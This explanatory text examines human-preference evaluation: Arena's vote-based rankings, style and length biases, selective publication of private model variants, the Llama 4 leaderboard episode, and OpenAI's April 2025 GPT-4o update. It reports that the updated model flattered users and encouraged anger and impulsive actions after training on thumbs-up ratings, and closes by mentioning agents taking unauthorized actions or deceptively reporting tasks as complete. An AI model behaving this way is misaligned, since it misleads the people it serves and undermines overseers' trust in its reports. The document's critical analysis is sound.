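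## Evidence from live systems: public votes and product feedback

Far more human judgments come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the site, reported in *$100M in eight months* in June 2026 that it had passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with more than 10 million visitors a month. The company earns money by selling evaluations, including to the developers it ranks.

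A high rank in public votes is good publicity, so developers have a reason to try to win votes as well as learn from them. ChatGPT's users also rate its answers, and in 2025 OpenAI used those ratings as a training reward. Public voting and ChatGPT's user ratings each produced a well-documented failure in April 2025.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

On Arena, a user types a prompt and gets responses from two unnamed models. The user can vote for either one, call a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. If the user continues the conversation, two new models take over, and both see the winning response as part of the conversation.

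According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes in mid-2025 were the first in their session. Google's Gemini models won less often in later votes, but the drop was smaller when the earlier response had come from another Gemini model.

Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and reports them on an Elo-style scale. It gives less weight to frequent matchups because some models appear more often than others. Next to each score, it shows the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow.

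The company also removes or corrects votes it considers unreliable. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a limit on repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, which affects less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a regression term for each bias.

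It handles style in a similar way. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, adds length, headings, bold text and lists as features in the Bradley–Terry model.

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score + Σ (coefficient × style difference)

style difference = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount), rescaled

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two responses by their combined length, so the same difference counts for more when the responses are short. Twenty extra tokens give a value of 0.02 before rescaling if the responses have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 40 and 20. AlpacaEval's length adjustment would treat the two cases alike. LMSYS also estimates a single length effect for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each model.

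Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival's would win about 56% of the time. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from sixth to eleventh place, Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS warns that the adjustment can remove real differences in quality, since a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better.

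A later Arena analysis also looked at emojis and emotional tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral responses lost to responses in every other tone except mildly negative. These results don't prove that tone made the difference, because cheerful responses may also differ in quality.

### Many opponents and unknown voters

A score based on comparisons with many opponents depends less on any single opponent than a win rate against a fixed baseline does. The prompts are also more varied than those in a fixed test set and closer to what people want to know. In the mid-2025 data, they were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. About 26% involved code, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas OpenAI's contractors often had to guess what a customer wanted.

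On the other hand, Arena doesn't tell voters what makes a good response, and researchers don't know who the voters are or whether they can judge the answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the users lean towards software developers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Defines "Best"?* that a single overall score often hides how models perform on different types of prompt. A company choosing a model for legal work may learn little from a ranking in which programmers cast many of the votes.

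Voters also miss factual errors, as paid annotators do in controlled studies. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checking. AI search agents checked claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and judged 87% of the claims true. Across models, accuracy and votes had a weak positive correlation, and Arena calls the two signals "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best scored lower as the ranking gave accuracy more weight.

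The weak correlation doesn't mean that voters prefer false answers. A refusal contains no false claims, but voters have good reason to reject it. A long response may contain an unimportant error and still be the more useful one. But a developer who trains only on votes can't count on accuracy improving with the score.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million comparisons with data they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10. Developers could see the results, release one variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

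Publishing only the highest score among several variants overstates a model's strength on average, even when the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. Two scores for the same model with that much noise differ by 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising.

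The expected excess grows with the number of tests. These figures assume identical variants and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 10 points.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A model with an extra 20 points has an expected win rate of 52.9% against an otherwise equal model. This small advantage can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

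Singh and colleagues' own simulation suggests a larger effect, but its figures conflict. One passage says that 10 variants add about 100 points, and another says that 20 variants add about 50. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to assume. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. For a model that wins half its votes, with no ties, the standard error of its score is about 347 / √votes, or 6 points after 3,000 votes, and the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high.

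LMArena also points out that fresh votes reduce the error. The error is therefore largest in the early score, which gets the most publicity. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest score, which starts about 22 points too high. If LMArena pools those votes with new ones, the excess falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and about 2 points after 9,000.

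Variants usually differ, however, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise is still 10, the best of 27 scores will be about 36 points above the average variant. About 25 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and the other 11 are luck. Collecting more votes removes only the luck. Arena considers it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable if votes measure quality well. But if voters overrate length and cheerfulness, choosing among variants also selects for those traits, even if no variant was trained on a reward.

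### Access to users' prompts

The companies that test most also collect the most prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company.

LMArena disputes how the paper treats open models and gives their share as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues list fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding them to the other downloadable models gives 38.6%, so the two counts are closer than the argument suggests. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for. It also says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than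 it did for OpenAI or xAI.

To measure how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues used SFT to train three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) |
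|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell slightly. LMArena objects that the experiment doesn't show a gain in live votes, because it used a model judge and a fixed set of prompts. The better results may also reflect useful practice on hard requests. Even so, all three models had been trained only with SFT at this stage, so a developer can raise a win rate by training for a particular leaderboard without using reward learning. InstructGPT's larger supply of customer prompts gave it a similar advantage over its SFT baseline.

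Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects an older mix of prompts. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a model that was good at those languages could have scored higher if it had stayed on the site.

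Some of the rules have since changed. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, a privately tested model's score is "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before the test ends, and Arena still shares conversations from those tests with them. Singh and colleagues' main proposal, that the site publish every score, would have ended selective reporting. Arena has instead kept to the principle that LMSYS (2024) set out before the dispute, that the leaderboard lists only models the public can use.

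### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a version that developers could not download took second place on the leaderboard, Tech Edition (2025) reported. The leaderboard's operator then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post on X included in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said it expects developers to interpret its rules differently than Meta had. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customized "to optimize for human preference", and it promised to tighten its policy.

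Meta had disclosed part of this. In its launch message, it attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", and the model's name on the leaderboard included "Experimental". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Heise notes that the leaderboard had no warning that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model.

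Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's responses were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When Arena adjusted for style, tone and emojis, the experimental version dropped in the ranking, so presentation probably explains part of its success.

A gap of 30 places between two versions of one model shows how much tuning for voters can matter, but not which kind of tuning Meta used. SFT on cheerful, well-formatted examples, reward learning from preferences, and selection among the 27 private variants could each have contributed. The downloadable version wasn't an SFT-only baseline either. People preferred the experimental version's answers, and it may well have been the more pleasant chatbot. The error was to treat its score as evidence about the downloadable version. Arena now requires developers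 that list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that they will release the same one.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it encouraged anger, impulsive actions and negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

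OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second account, from May 2, it said that it combines several rewards in reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and added more recent data.

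Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

Changes that are harmless individually can do damage together. For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9.

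| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The honest answer still scores higher after 0.4 of the weight moves to approval. Moving another 0.4 makes the flattering answer score higher, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, with mostly good results, and gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the model because of the users'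 response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added as a reward. A good result could therefore partly reflect training on that signal, as it could when a model judge also supplies the reward. People may also enjoy a flattering answer at the time and only later see that it was bad advice.

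OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, for some updates, let volunteers try the model first. It also committed to announcing even small updates, along with their known limitations.

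The two accounts show that the failure happened and that good user ratings didn't prevent it. They also explain plausibly how the ratings could have led to the behaviour, but OpenAI wrote them within days and didn't report training the model again without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

The case also cannot show how often user feedback causes such failures. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Companies rarely explain updates that went well and may not notice milder failures, so there is no reliable total from which to calculate a rate.

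It's also unclear whether SFT alone would have avoided the problem. An SFT model trained on carefully written answers would not have been trained to maximize an approval score. But if OpenAI had chosen its SFT examples by their thumbs-up ratings, the examples would have carried the same bias. The change might have been slower, since one round of SFT on the preferred response from each pair can at most double a response's probability, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

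### Reward models in place of voters

Live voting can also support controlled experiments. In 2024, LMArena used nine reward models to select from the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. It used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's selections, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Only the reward model differed, so the votes showed which reward model led to responses that users preferred. If LMArena had also trained a copy with SFT on the selected responses, it could have compared the two kinds of training on users' own prompts.

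By July 2026, Arena was using a reward model trained on millions of votes to score new models within an hour, before enough people had voted. In a test on models released after its training data ended, its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, the reward model picked the better one over 90% of the time.

Those models had not been trained to score well on this reward model. Arena recommends using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool, which amounts to best-of-n sampling with whole models as the candidates. Heavy selection of this kind risks the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Arena guards against this by updating the automatic score once enough people have voted. Live votes can correct the reward model's mistakes, but not a preference for flattery or confident errors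 if the voters share it.

Arena has also begun to rank models on evidence other than votes. Since June 2026, its leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, has used signals such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections. In October, Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announced an index of how often agents take unauthorized actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively report a task as complete.
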